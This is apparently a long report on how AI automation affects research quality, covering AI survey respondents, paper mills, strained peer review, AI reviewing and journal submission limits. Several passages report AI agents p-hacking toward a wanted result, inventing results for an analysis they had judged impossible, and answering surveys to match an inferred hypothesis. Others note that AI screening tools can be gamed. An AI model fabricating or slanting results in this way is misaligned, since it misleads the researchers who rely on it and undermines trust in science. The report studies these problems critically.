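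Newer models resist some kinds of pressure. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which agents played researchers with strong views on immigration. 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported significant results that fitted their role, while none running Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna did. But GPT-6-Luna also found something significant in 98% of the empty trials, so a model can resist a political slant and still search for significant results when someone wants a compelling one.

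In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), reviewers found no sign that an agent free to choose its experiments had hidden or misrepresented any of them, though 7 of 11 people surveyed had expected it to p-hack or cherry-pick. This evidence comes from only two projects, both in machine learning.

### When the participants are AI too

Automated research and AI respondents could make each other's errors worse. Suppose a pipeline posts an experiment online and some of the respondents are AI agents. They infer the hypothesis and give the answers it predicts, as Westwood suspects his agent did. The pipeline finds the expected effect and writes the paper without any person looking at the data. A system such as Auto-Psych, which revises its theories to fit the answers, could end up describing how language models respond rather than how people do.

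Larger samples would make this problem worse. If the human participants showed no effect but 10% of the sample were agents like Westwood's, increasing the sample from 500 to 10,000 would raise the chance of a false positive from about 12% to about 93%. More studies don't help if they share the same bias. In the model in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), extra AI output reduces random error but not shared bias.

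This chain of events is inferred from separate experiments, neither of which observed it directly. Westwood did not have an automated researcher analyze his agent's answers, and Gunsilius and colleagues gave their agents finished datasets. The low rates of AI respondents on Prolific suggest that it would currently be uncommon there. A pipeline that recruited through an open link would be much more exposed.

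### What cheap studies could fix

The savings could also pay for better evidence. The table starts from the case where 1 in 50 hypotheses is true and only 25% of positive results are correct.

| Change | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 99% power, with 2.3 times as many participants | 20 | 49 | 29% |
| 0.5% false-alarm rate, with 1.7 times as many participants | 16 | 5 | 77% |
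| Repeat every positive study on new participants | 13 | 2 | 84% |

Using extra participants to detect more effects does little good unless researchers also demand stronger evidence. Repeating the positive studies works best, and it takes only 65 more studies rather than another 1,000. Auto-Psych paid participants about $78 per experiment. At that rate, the 65 studies would cost about $5,000, though small effects would need larger samples.

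The repeat study has to use the original analysis. If flexible analysis had produced the first results, with a 20% false-alarm rate, repeating the studies with the same analysis would raise the share of positive results that are true from 8% to 57%. If the agent searched for significance again in the repeat, that share would rise to only 25%.

Agents are already useful for checking published work. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had them rewrite the analyses of 48 social science papers. For the three best agents, the new estimates had the same sign as the originals over 85% of the time and fell within the original 95% confidence interval over 70% of the time. In a Columbia University blog post, *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, Jessica (2026) points out that rerunning a paper's analysis with every reasonable variation is now trivial. But agents need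 watching here too. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Code completed 93% of its tasks correctly, but when a prompt pushed for confirmation, both of the agents tested made up results for an analysis they had correctly judged impossible to complete.

Agents can also correct for their own searching. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tightens its significance threshold according to how many times it may revise an idea. The system found two to four times as many significant hypotheses as earlier methods, and data scientists who reviewed them judged fewer than 5% to be false discoveries, compared with 20 to 25% for the earlier methods. However, the correction doesn't account for the number of separate ideas tested, so about five out of 100 false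 ideas could still pass.

Publishing null results wouldn't change the percentages in the table, but readers could see how many tests lay behind each success. It would also reduce the exaggeration of effect sizes. With 100 participants, a correlation must reach about 0.20 to be significant, so if the true value is 0.10, every significant positive estimate is about twice the true value or more. Writing up a null result can take a person weeks, and automation removes most of that work. In the 1-in-50 example, 931 of the 935 null results would be correct, which makes them far more reliable than the positive ones.

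Automation would raise the share of true findings if researchers used the savings to repeat positive results before testing weaker ideas. They would also need to choose their analysis in advance, as preregistration is meant to ensure, and report every test. Someone must check that the participants are people, and repeat studies should preferably use a different participant pool so that the same bogus respondents can't distort both results.

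## What do paper mills show about mass-produced research?

Long before AI agents could write papers, researchers could buy authorship from paper mills, businesses that produce fabricated or formulaic papers. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that more than 400,000 suspected mill papers appeared over 20 years and that mills earn tens of millions of dollars a year. Most of what is known about mills comes from medicine and engineering, but they are the closest precedent for what happens when manuscripts become easy to produce.

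### What a mill sells

Paper mill customers need publications more than findings. Some professions require papers for promotion, and George Washington University notes that young professionals in many places lack the training or resources to do publishable research. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (Richardson, Hong et al., 2025) cites a survey of medical residents in southwest China in which 46.7% admitted buying or selling papers, letting others write papers for them, or writing papers for others. The question also covered favors between colleagues, so the share who paid a mill is probably much lower.

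Paper mills keep costs down by using templates and changing the gene or the type of cancer from one manuscript to the next. They also reuse images and invent data. They sell places on the author list, often to people who have never worked together, and may charge more for papers in prestigious journals. One Russian mill sold papers to more than 800 scholars in at least 39 countries.

Many mills also arrange for their papers to be accepted. They can plant reviewers who quickly write favorable reports, or work with the guest editor of a special issue (a collection of papers on one topic). A corrupt guest editor can accept dozens of papers at once.

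A few editors can let through many bad papers. Richardson's team identified 45 suspicious editors at the journal PLOS ONE, 0.25% of the journal's editors, who had handled 30.2% of its retracted articles. The team had picked most of them because of problems with papers they accepted, so they were bound to account for a disproportionate share of retractions. But more than half had also written papers that the journal retracted, and one group mostly sent their submissions to one another.

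Brokers connect the mills with journals. One broker, the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), lists on its website the journals in which it guarantees publication. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. One of them, a journal about HIV/AIDS care, published an article on roasting hazelnuts. Scopus, an index of journals, covered 39 of the listed journals in 2020 and later dropped 13 of them (33%), compared with 0.5% of all its journals. Some employers only count papers in indexed journals, so ARDA removed some of the dropped journals from its list and added new ones.

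### The collapse of Hindawi

Hindawi published open-access journals and charged authors a fee for each paper. Wiley, a much larger publisher, bought it in 2021. One Hindawi journal grew from about 200 papers a year to 2,429 in only part of 2022, mainly through special issues, according to Times Higher Education's *Beware ballooning publication rates, says research fraudbuster* (2022).

In April 2022 a chief editor raised concerns about one special issue. Hindawi's staff checked the rest of the journal and found the same suspicious reviewers on many papers. They then searched reviewer records across the company and found those reviewers at other journals. Some reviews contained duplicated text, and some reviewers had responded extremely quickly. Retraction Watch's *Hindawi and Wiley to retract over 500 papers* (2022) reported that Hindawi announced in September that it would retract 511 papers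 from 16 journals.

Hindawi selected those 511 papers by reviewer activity alone. This was much faster than proving that each paper's data were fake, but it means a retraction doesn't show that the findings were false. Only the publisher had the records for this kind of search, but the blogger jamesclaims points out in *The Hindawi Files. Part 2* that outsiders had publicly reported obvious signs of mill activity before either company took notice.

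Hindawi stopped publishing special issues from mid-October 2022 to mid-January 2023. In March 2023 the Web of Science index dropped 19 Hindawi journals, and Wiley later closed four that paper mills had heavily compromised. Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 articles in 2023, more than all publishers combined in any earlier year, according to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023). *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) found that Hindawi had retracted 11,486 articles by February 2026, about 3% of everything it had published.

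The pause cost Wiley $9 million in revenue in one quarter. In December 2023 the company said it would drop the Hindawi name and expected to lose $35–40 million in revenue that fiscal year, according to Retraction Watch's *Wiley to stop using Hindawi name amid $18 million revenue decline* (2023). The expected loss was about 2% of Wiley's total revenue of roughly $1.9 billion.

### How fast suspected mill papers multiply

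Richardson and colleagues combined several experts' lists into a collection of 32,786 suspected mill papers. They compared how fast the collection grew with the growth in retractions, all papers, and papers with comments on PubPeer, a website that readers use mostly to report problems. The last column shows each growth rate extended over ten years.

| | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
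| Suspected mill papers | 1.5 years | About 100-fold |
| Retracted papers | 3.3 years | About 8-fold |
| Papers with PubPeer comments | 3.6 years | About 7-fold |
| All papers | 15 years | 1.6-fold |

The figure for mill papers is the least certain, because the number of known fakes also rises when more people look for them. The researchers acknowledge that large-scale fraud may be older than the trend suggests. They also think most mill papers remain undetected, so the collection can't show how many exist.

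The evidence that publishers leave known problems uncorrected is stronger. Publishers had retracted only 28.7% of the suspected mill papers that the team could trace. The team also found 2,213 papers linked by duplicated images, which implies that the studies did not take place as described. Publishers had retracted 34.1% of these. Papers that shared images tended to appear at about the same time and with the same publishers, as one would expect if mills place them in batches.

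### A quarter of a million flagged cancer papers

Scancar and colleagues trained a language model to recognize mill papers from their titles and abstracts. They used 2,202 retracted mill papers and the same number of presumably genuine ones, setting some aside for testing. The model then screened 2,647,471 cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024 and flagged 261,245, or 9.87%. The flagged share rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. In 2022 it exceeded 10% even in the most cited tenth of journals.

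In two tests, the model caught 87% of mill papers. It wrongly flagged 4% of genuine papers in the first test and 1% in the second, which was larger. The formula that corrects the share of participants who fail an AI test also works here:

| Genuine papers wrongly flagged | Estimated share of cancer papers from mills | Flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 9% |
| 4% | 7% | 38% |

Scancar and colleagues estimate that about 30% of flags would be wrong if 10% of cancer papers came from mills. The model flagged only about 1% of papers from the early 2000s, which fits the lower error rate better than a rate of 4%. But the model may make more mistakes on recent papers about fashionable topics that mills have copied.

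A bigger weakness is that the genuine papers came mostly from four prestigious journals, Nordic countries and highly cited Taiwanese research. The model may therefore have learned partly to tell elite papers from ordinary ones, which would make it wrong more often in practice than in the tests.

This matters most for China, where the model flagged 36% of papers, compared with 2% in the United States. Scancar and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that 90% of the mill papers the model missed had Chinese first authors. That is weak evidence against bias, because nearly all the mill papers in the tests must have been Chinese. A better test would use many ordinary Chinese papers that experts had checked by hand.

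A flag shows only that a title and abstract resemble those of retracted mill papers. The paper may come from a mill, it may be honest work that a mill copied, or the model may be wrong. The study is good evidence that mill-like writing has become common in cancer research, but it can't establish that any particular paper is fake. Three journals use the model to screen submissions, and people make the final decisions.

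### Tortured phrases

Odd wording is a more obvious sign of fraud in some papers. To get copied text past plagiarism checks, people used software that replaced words with synonyms. The software also changed technical terms, so "artificial intelligence" might become "counterfeit consciousness". Investigators call these substitutions "tortured phrases", and they are easy to search for because an expert would almost never write one.

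Richardson and colleagues searched for tortured phrases and flagged 183 of 19,969 conferences run by the engineering society IEEE. At least seven conference series had unusually many papers with these phrases every year they ran. According to Journalology's *Detecting paper mills*, Wiley also checked for tortured phrases in a six-tool screening service, which flagged 10–13% of manuscripts in a trial.

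A language model can reword a copied paragraph without introducing tortured phrases, because it can keep the technical terms. These phrases will still expose old papers, but a fall in their number wouldn't show that fraud had declined.

Models trained on old mill papers can miss papers written from new templates. The number of flagged cancer papers peaked in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and then fell slightly. Scancar and colleagues suggest that publishers may have begun to block more mill papers, that mills may have switched templates, or that the database may still lack some recent papers. Their data can't show which explanation is right.

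### Formulaic papers from real data

A paper mill can use real public data instead of inventing its own. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) examines and interviews thousands of Americans in each two-year cycle, and anyone can download the results. A recent cycle had more than 700 variables. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* notes that such respected data give a paper instant credibility.

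Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, found 341 NHANES papers that each linked a single factor to a health condition. About four such papers appeared per year from 2014 to 2021, but 190 appeared in 2024 by October 9. Authors often used only some of the available years of data without explaining why. For example, two papers linked the same measure of inflammation to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although data were available from 1999 to 2020.

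Depression was the most common topic, with 28 papers. Each reported a significant result without allowing for the other tests people had run on the same data. Suchak and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a stricter threshold:

threshold = 0.05 × rank / (number of tests × c)

Here c is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/28, or about 3.9. The significance threshold was therefore about 0.0005 for the smallest p-value and about 0.006 for the 13th smallest. Thirteen of the 28 findings remained significant.

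The other 15 findings could still be true. For instance, two of the papers linked depression to physical activity, but only one of those findings remained significant after the correction. The correction is strict because it allows for any kind of relationship between the tests. But it is also lenient here because it counts only the 28 published findings, leaving out any tests that found nothing and went unpublished. Suchak and colleagues applied the correction only to the depression findings.

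They also don't claim that mills wrote these papers. An ordinary researcher could produce one quickly with free software, and some of the findings may be useful. The increase began in 2022, so language models can't explain all of it, although the models probably made writing easier.

Later work suggests the problem extends well beyond 341 papers. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* found 411 NHANES papers that studied the same factor and outcome as at least one other. The number of such papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. The GRADE Working Group (2026) describes an analysis of nine public datasets that found about 11,577 more papers in 2025 than expected from earlier trends. At least one journal has since issued guidelines, *Journal of Global Health’s Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big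 Data Repositories*.

### Are there mills in psychology?

None of these studies measured how common mills are in psychology or the social sciences, so their percentages don't apply there. But the problem may extend beyond medicine and engineering. ARDA's list included a special education journal, and the NHANES papers on depression show that psychological topics attract formulaic work.

The cancer study flagged less than 2% of papers in areas such as population studies and supportive care, compared with more than 10% in laboratory biology. Mills may be less interested in studies of people, but a model trained mostly on laboratory papers may also miss fakes in other fields. A fake survey needs no microscope images or chemical reagents, so investigators would have fewer clues. A low count in psychology would therefore be only weak evidence that fakes are rare there.

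### Why corrections arrive too late

Oppenlaender reports a median delay before retraction of 480 days at Hindawi and 1,568 days at PLOS. If suspected mill papers double every 1.5 years, annual production would grow by about 80% in 480 days and more than sevenfold in 1,568 days. IEEE's median was 41 days, so publishers can act faster, although most of its retraction notices gave little or no explanation.

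Slow retractions also weaken screening. Developers train detectors such as the cancer model on retracted papers, so the detectors are best at recognizing methods mills used several years ago. New fakes may get through until someone exposes enough of them to train another model. Investigators can also search for shared reviewers or images, which don't depend on writing style, but mills can change those too.

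Demand for paper-mill articles survives each crackdown. ARDA found new journals when indexes dropped the old ones, and a Hindawi executive told Retraction Watch that closing a reviewer ring at one publisher can move it to another. Retraction Watch's *Wiley journal retracts over 200 more papers* reported that mass retractions later reached Wiley journals that had never belonged to Hindawi. As long as employers reward researchers for the number of papers they publish, cheaper manuscripts will probably lead to more submissions.

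### How automated research differs

An automated study can use real data, as the three Explore Science manuscripts did. Retraction is meant for fraudulent or seriously wrong papers, so it does little about an accurate study that adds almost nothing.

A researcher who automates a study also doesn't need to pay a mill or bribe an editor. Investigators often catch mills through their business dealings, such as websites that guarantee publication, reviewers who work together, or batches of papers with the same images. A researcher working alone with an automated pipeline may leave none of these clues.

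Paper mills could lose customers who use cheap AI to generate their own manuscripts. But AI tools don't provide a guest editor who has agreed to accept the paper, so mills may put more effort into selling acceptance.

The NHANES papers are a closer precedent for automated research than the fake papers Hindawi published. They used real data, and many of their authors may have done nothing dishonest. Editors therefore have to judge whether such papers are worth publishing, which can't be determined by checking for fraud.

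## Is peer review being overwhelmed?

An expert has to spend time judging whether an honest but formulaic paper deserves publication. A large influx of such papers can do harm even if every reviewer works as well as before. Suppose authors submit 1,000 good papers a year, and reviewers accept half of them and 5% of the poor ones.

| Poor papers submitted | Good papers accepted | Poor papers accepted | Share of published papers that are poor |
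|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 50 | 9% |
| 3,000 | 500 | 150 | 23% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 500 | 50% |

The reviewers are equally good in every row. To get from the last row back to 9%, they would have to accept only 0.5% of poor papers while reading 5.5 times as many manuscripts. If journals had room for only 550 articles and chose at random among the 1,000 that reviewers approved, they would publish about 275 good papers instead of 500.

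If good submissions also grew tenfold, the share would stay at 9%, but there would be ten times as much to read. The damage therefore depends on both the number and the quality of the extra manuscripts.

### How fast are submissions growing?

The psychology journal *Cyberpsychology* received 780 submissions in 2025, 55% more than the year before, according to its *Decisions and Reviews Statistics for 2025*. Another 507 arrived in the first half of 2026, about as many as in all of 2024, and the journal stopped accepting submissions for the summer. Little of this increase reached reviewers, because the editors rejected 87% of the 2025 submissions themselves. They sent only 100 out for review, and decisions on those took an average of 139 days, down from 175.

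PsyArXiv was affected more severely. A rush of low-quality submissions in August 2025 prompted its new approval rule, and many papers that were already public disappeared until moderators could check them. More than 100 volunteers took three weeks to clear the backlog. Some general archives have since closed because of AI-generated submissions, and their authors are now trying PsyArXiv, according to SIPS's *What does a future archive of scientific psychology look like?* (2026).

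Other servers report both more papers and more rejections. SocArXiv accepted 3,162 papers in 2025, 20% more than in 2024, but rejected a much larger share of submissions than it used to. engrXiv, an engineering server, posted nearly 1,200 papers, up from about 640, even though it declined roughly half of what it received. Its *Wrap of 2025* (2025) attributes the rise partly to greater visibility and partly to AI-generated spam.

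Editors at individual journals describe similar growth. Meijer and Webster (2026) report in *An Explosion of Submissions* that submissions to *Information Polity* have more than doubled since 2023. Belshaw (2026) reports in *What we talk about when we talk about LLM-assisted journal articles* that *Learning, Media and Technology* expects over 2,000 submissions this year. These cases probably exaggerate the general trend, because editors whose submissions are steady have little reason to write about them.

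Journals using ScholarOne, a common submission system, received 3.86 million manuscripts in 2025, up 7%, according to Hansen's *The Pressure Point* (2026). Submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were 33% higher than a year earlier. That may overstate the full-year rise, because first-quarter submissions rose 17% in 2025 but the full-year total rose only 7%.

Submissions rose 81% at journals that had received fewer than 15 manuscripts a quarter in 2025, compared with 20% at those that had received more than 1,500. Dahl (2026) notes in *Is Growth Always Good News?* that weak AI-assisted papers aimed at journals that can't screen them could explain this pattern, but so could honest growth in new fields. Some of the small journals may also just have been rebounding from a slow 2025.

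Dahl, who runs ScholarOne, thinks rejections without outside review are a reasonable guide to quality. These rejections rose by 72% between 2022 and 2025, while all editorial decisions rose by 43%. His ratios imply that acceptances rose by only about 17%, so editors have kept out most of the extra papers. But some of those papers may have been good, because editors who run short of reviewers have to reject more. Turner (2026), in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, quotes a letter from a journal that rejected his paper unread because its "reviewing capacity has not been able to keep pace".

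### More papers, worse papers or better English?

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints from 2018 to mid-2024. They counted each author as an AI adopter from the first abstract that looked AI-assisted, then compared that author's output with that of similar researchers who had not adopted AI. Adopters' output rose by 36% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities).

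The gain was largest for scholars with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43 to 89% depending on the server, compared with 24 to 46% for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This suggests part of the growth comes from people who had findings to report but struggled to write them up in English. However, the study can't show that AI caused the increase. An author has to post a paper to count as an adopter, so the apparent adoption date is likely to fall in a productive period.

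The team also measured how complex the writing was by the length of its words and sentences. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to reach a journal or conference if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely to if they were AI-assisted. Editors can no longer take sophisticated prose as a sign of careful work. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, says in Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that AI gives articles "a kind of gloss" when "the underlying argument isn't quite there".

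*More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of *Organization Science*, a leading management journal, to examine how editors assessed the submissions they rejected. Preprints don't provide this information. The journal received 42% more submissions in 2024 and 2025 than in the previous two years. The team scored each abstract with Pangram, an AI detector, and followed the manuscripts that arrived after ChatGPT's release.

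| Pangram's AI score | Manuscripts | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Light AI use did no visible harm, since the difference in invitations to revise between the first two rows could easily be chance. Manuscripts written largely by AI did much worse. But when the team compared papers by the same authors, AI use no longer made a significant difference to the decision. So people who write weak papers may rely more on AI, rather than AI making a given author's papers worse.

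Gartenberg and colleagues also report a sharp decline in writing quality, but this finding is less convincing. Their main measure, Flesch Reading Ease, depends only on the length of words and sentences. Kusumegi's team used the same scale to measure complexity and found that human-written papers tended to be more successful when they were harder to read. AI-written abstracts at *Organization Science* were harder to read, but they were also more specific and used the passive voice less. The editors' decisions are better evidence about quality.

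Career incentives seem to explain part of the surge. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking business schools by their articles in 24 journals, and some schools responded by publishing more in them. After ChatGPT's release, annual submissions per school rose by about 1.2 more at those schools than at similar schools that had not responded to the ranking. Papers with signs of AI accounted for all of that difference. When schools in mainland China and Hong Kong were excluded, the difference shrank to about 0.8 and became less certain.

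So far the journal has kept most of this material out, and nearly all its published abstracts still score as human-written. But it needed many more volunteers to do this, going from 6 to 11 deputy editors and from about 30 to 60 active senior editors. Some deputies handle over 250 manuscripts a year. If heavily AI-written submissions grew tenfold and editors kept inviting 3.2% of them to revise, such papers would make up 24% of all invitations to revise instead of 3%. Editors would also have to screen more than 4,000 extra manuscripts to find any good ones among them.

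Rejected papers can also go to other journals. The team found that 1.9% of the heavily AI-written rejected papers (only about 8 of 412) had later appeared in another journal, compared with 0.8% of those with little or no AI writing. None of the 8 appeared in a selective journal. Most of the others were probably still under review somewhere.

### Who admits to using AI?

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that about 70% of 5,114 leading journals had an AI policy, which nearly always allowed authors to use AI for writing if they disclosed it. AI-like writing increased just as fast in those journals as in the rest. Of the 75,172 papers published since 2023 that He and Bu could read in full, 76 disclosed AI help with writing. The disclosure rate had reached 0.43% by early 2025, when they estimated one disclosure for every 40 papers with statistical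 signs of AI.

The figures exaggerate how much authors hide. He and Bu searched the methods and acknowledgments, but some journals collect disclosures in a submission form or cover letter that readers never see. The rules are also vague about whether authors must disclose using AI to correct grammar. Still, some authors may keep quiet because they worry that reviewers will think less of the work.

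Asking researchers directly about AI use seems to increase disclosure. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found disclosures in 64% of submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and in 40% of papers at EMNLP, a language processing conference that uses a checklist. Computer scientists may also be more comfortable than other researchers admitting to AI use. But 95 of the ICLR submissions contained an identical statement that AI had only polished the language, so an editor could learn little from it about any one paper.

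Editors may not act on a missing AI disclosure. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, Munger (2026) describes three requests within two months to review papers that he considered largely or substantially AI-generated. None had a full disclosure, and in each case the journal's editors told him they would do nothing about it. He identified the AI text by its style, so he could have been wrong about some of it. He thinks editors could reject such papers on their merits.

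### Are reviewers giving up?

Researchers accepted 43% of ScholarOne's invitations to review in 2018 and 22% in 2024, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026). The number of invitations more than doubled over that period, so the number accepted didn't fall. At these rates, 100 invitations in 2018 would yield 43 acceptances, and 200 in 2024 would yield 44.

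Total reviewing therefore seems to have held roughly steady. But the pool of reviewers grew by 54%, so the average member now agrees to about a third fewer reviews. Finding one reviewer takes about 4.5 invitations, up from 2.3 in 2018, according to American Nurse's *The Writing Mind*. Silverchair, which owns ScholarOne, reports that for every 100 invitations, editors spend a combined 407 days waiting for people who decline or never answer. It thinks editors could do better by asking people they already have a relationship with and by inviting more reviewers from Southeast Asia. It concludes that peer review is under strain "but working".

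Large conferences have recruited more reviewers. The AI conference AAAI received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its program committee to 28,000 members (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*), so each member had fewer papers to cover on average. The submissions had 75,000 authors, so at least 47,000 people submitted work but did not serve on the committee. A conference can expand this way if it accepts less experienced reviewers, but a psychology journal that needs two specialists in visual memory has far fewer people to ask.

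### How many reviews does AI write?

In a survey of 1,645 researchers by the publisher Frontiers, 53% of reviewers said they used AI tools in peer review, according to Manusights, a vendor's blog. That includes people who used AI only to check their grammar. Estimates from AI detectors of the share of reviews written by AI are lower, and they vary with the threshold for flagging a review.

| Where | What the figure counts | Share of reviews |
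|---|---|---|
| *Organization Science*, early 2026 | At least some AI writing | Over 30% |
| ICLR 2026 | Fully AI-generated | 21% |
| *Nature Communications*, in a 2025 study | AI-generated | About 12% |
| ICLR 2024 | AI-assisted | 15.8% |

The first figure comes from Gartenberg and colleagues, and the second from Manusights. The other two come from *AI Content Peer Review Strained as 100+ Publishers Act* (Blake, 2026), a news article that summarizes earlier studies.

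Even a modest share of AI-assisted reviews can affect many papers. ICLR submissions got about four reviews each in 2024, and 49.4% of submissions had at least one that was AI-assisted. About 15.8% of all reviews were AI-assisted, and if these had been spread at random, about 50% of submissions would have had at least one (1 − 0.842⁴). If the share were 21%, about 61% would. Hardly any would have four, so most authors would still get at least one human opinion.

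### What AI reviews pay attention to

Gartenberg and colleagues compared different reviews of the same manuscript, allowing for each reviewer's usual habits. Fully AI-written reviews gave more attention to theory than human ones, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and less to data, by slightly more than a quarter of a standard deviation. They were also much harder to read, and as a group they covered a narrower range of topics.

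The team measured attention by counting words such as "mechanism" or "sample", which doesn't show whether a criticism was correct. They also found only 118 heavily AI-written reviews. Still, a shift away from data is worrying in behavioral science, where a reviewer needs to ask who the participants were and how the researchers excluded some of them.

These reviews did not measurably change which papers the journal rejected. Gartenberg and colleagues think editors probably ignored them and relied on the human reviewers or their own judgment. That protects the journal but leaves the editor with more work when a reviewer hands the job to a chatbot.

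### Can AI do the reviewing?

AI review is attractive because its capacity can grow as fast as submissions do. Evaluation, internal review and formatting cost about $8 per manuscript in the Explore Science system. At that price, checking all 11,000 papers in the opening example would cost about $90,000, with no wait for volunteer reviewers. AI can also do checks that few reviewers have time for, such as comparing every statistic in the text with the tables. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that specialized agents could verify claims and flag inconsistent methods, though they are uncertain whether this would help overall.

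The argument against AI review is that the author and the reviewer may use similar models and miss the same mistakes. In Dahl's example, an author's chatbot supplies an invented reference, and a reviewer who relies on AI to get through the paper may not catch it either. Bertran and colleagues found some evidence of such a blind spot in data analysis. Their AI auditor approved reports that still leaned towards the conclusion favored by the instructions used to produce them. Using several models might help if someone checks which of them agree with experts, since models don't all judge alike. At Agents4Science, GPT-5 scored papers far lower than Gemini did.

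The AI tools that some hope will relieve peer review can also be gamed, as Ananya (2026) describes in the Science News article *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. An author who can use the same tool as the journal has an advantage in gaming it.

Suppose that, in the opening example, an AI screen rejects 80% of the 10,000 poor papers and 5% of the 1,000 good ones before people see them. Reviewers then read 2,950 manuscripts instead of 11,000. They accept 100 of the 2,000 remaining poor papers and 475 of the 950 remaining good ones, so the poor share of published work falls from 50% to 17%. If authors revise each draft until the screen approves it, without improving the research, all 11,000 reach reviewers and the poor share returns to 50%.

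Revising a paper to pass an AI screen can improve it, however, if the author corrects a miscalculated average or removes an invented reference. Making a weak argument sound more convincing doesn't improve the paper. AI is therefore safest for checks that an author can pass only by fixing the fault, and riskiest for judging whether a study is original or important.

Researchers seem to prefer this narrower role. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) cites findings that more than 60% rejected having AI write the first review, while 57% accepted using it to assist a human reviewer, for example by answering questions about the manuscript. Psychology editors disagree with one another, and APS's *AI Revolution or Revulsion?* found differing views even across the association's seven journals.

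## What could journals check that is costly to fake?

An AI reviewer can find a miscalculated average, but it can't verify from a manuscript that anyone took part in the study. Journals, conferences and preprint servers have therefore begun to ask authors for more than the manuscript. Few of their options come close to an ideal requirement, which would be easy to meet for an honest researcher with a fast automated pipeline, harder for a careless one who submits the pipeline's output unread, and hardest for a fabricator who invents the data.

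| Requirement | Honest researcher | Careless researcher | Fabricator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two submissions a month | Some finished papers wait | Most unread drafts wait | Other people submit the rest |
| A recorded talk | Some hours per paper | Has to learn what the paper says | Some hours per paper |
| A second sample | About $1,000 for 500 people | The same, and most false findings fail | Almost nothing |
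| A record signed by the platform | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Has to pay participants |
| A plan accepted in advance | Months of waiting | Months of waiting, and no choice of analysis afterwards | Months of waiting |
| An automated reference check | Almost nothing | Has to remove invented references | Almost nothing |

### Two papers a month

On October 1, 2026, the preprint server arXiv began limiting everyone to two new submissions per calendar month. Boboris (2026) writes in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that the time it takes to write a paper used to limit how much each person submitted, and that moderators dealt individually with the few who submitted far more. In September arXiv received 40,363 submissions, nearly twice as many as two years earlier, and they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* (Cutts, 2026)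 puts the number of volunteer moderators at about 300, or one for about every 135 submissions that month.

The limit covers all subjects and counts rejected submissions, but not papers that a co-author submits, as theHigherGeometer (2026) points out. A separate limit of three active submissions at a time dates from 2024.

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors submit many poor papers, which can delay everyone else's by days or weeks. Avasthi (2026) replies that arXiv should act against those authors. Under the cap, a laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work has to hold one back, and so does a student posting thesis chapters. Because rejected papers count toward the cap, authors also have a reason not to submit unusual papers.

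Anyone with enough collaborators can easily get around the cap. The Explore Science system took about 17 hours per manuscript, so one copy running nonstop could write about 43 in a 30-day month. At two submissions each, 22 people could submit them all. The cap limits someone working alone, but a paper mill that already sells authorship to strangers has plenty of names to use. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects members of large, legitimate collaborations to take turns submitting too.

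arXiv also made it harder to open fresh accounts in January, when it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one. Previously an academic email address was enough. The change is hardest on newcomers and independent scholars who don't know anyone to ask.

arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October, another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October is a day longer than September, and the daily average rose by only about 1%. Growth may have slowed, although one month is too little to tell, and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the author cap. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools.

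### Twenty minutes on camera

AI now lets people make progress on important problems without understanding them, according to *Explaining the New Policies* from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. For 2027, STOC is therefore trying a limit of five submissions per author, public posting of every submission under its authors' names, and a required video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI but should disclose how.

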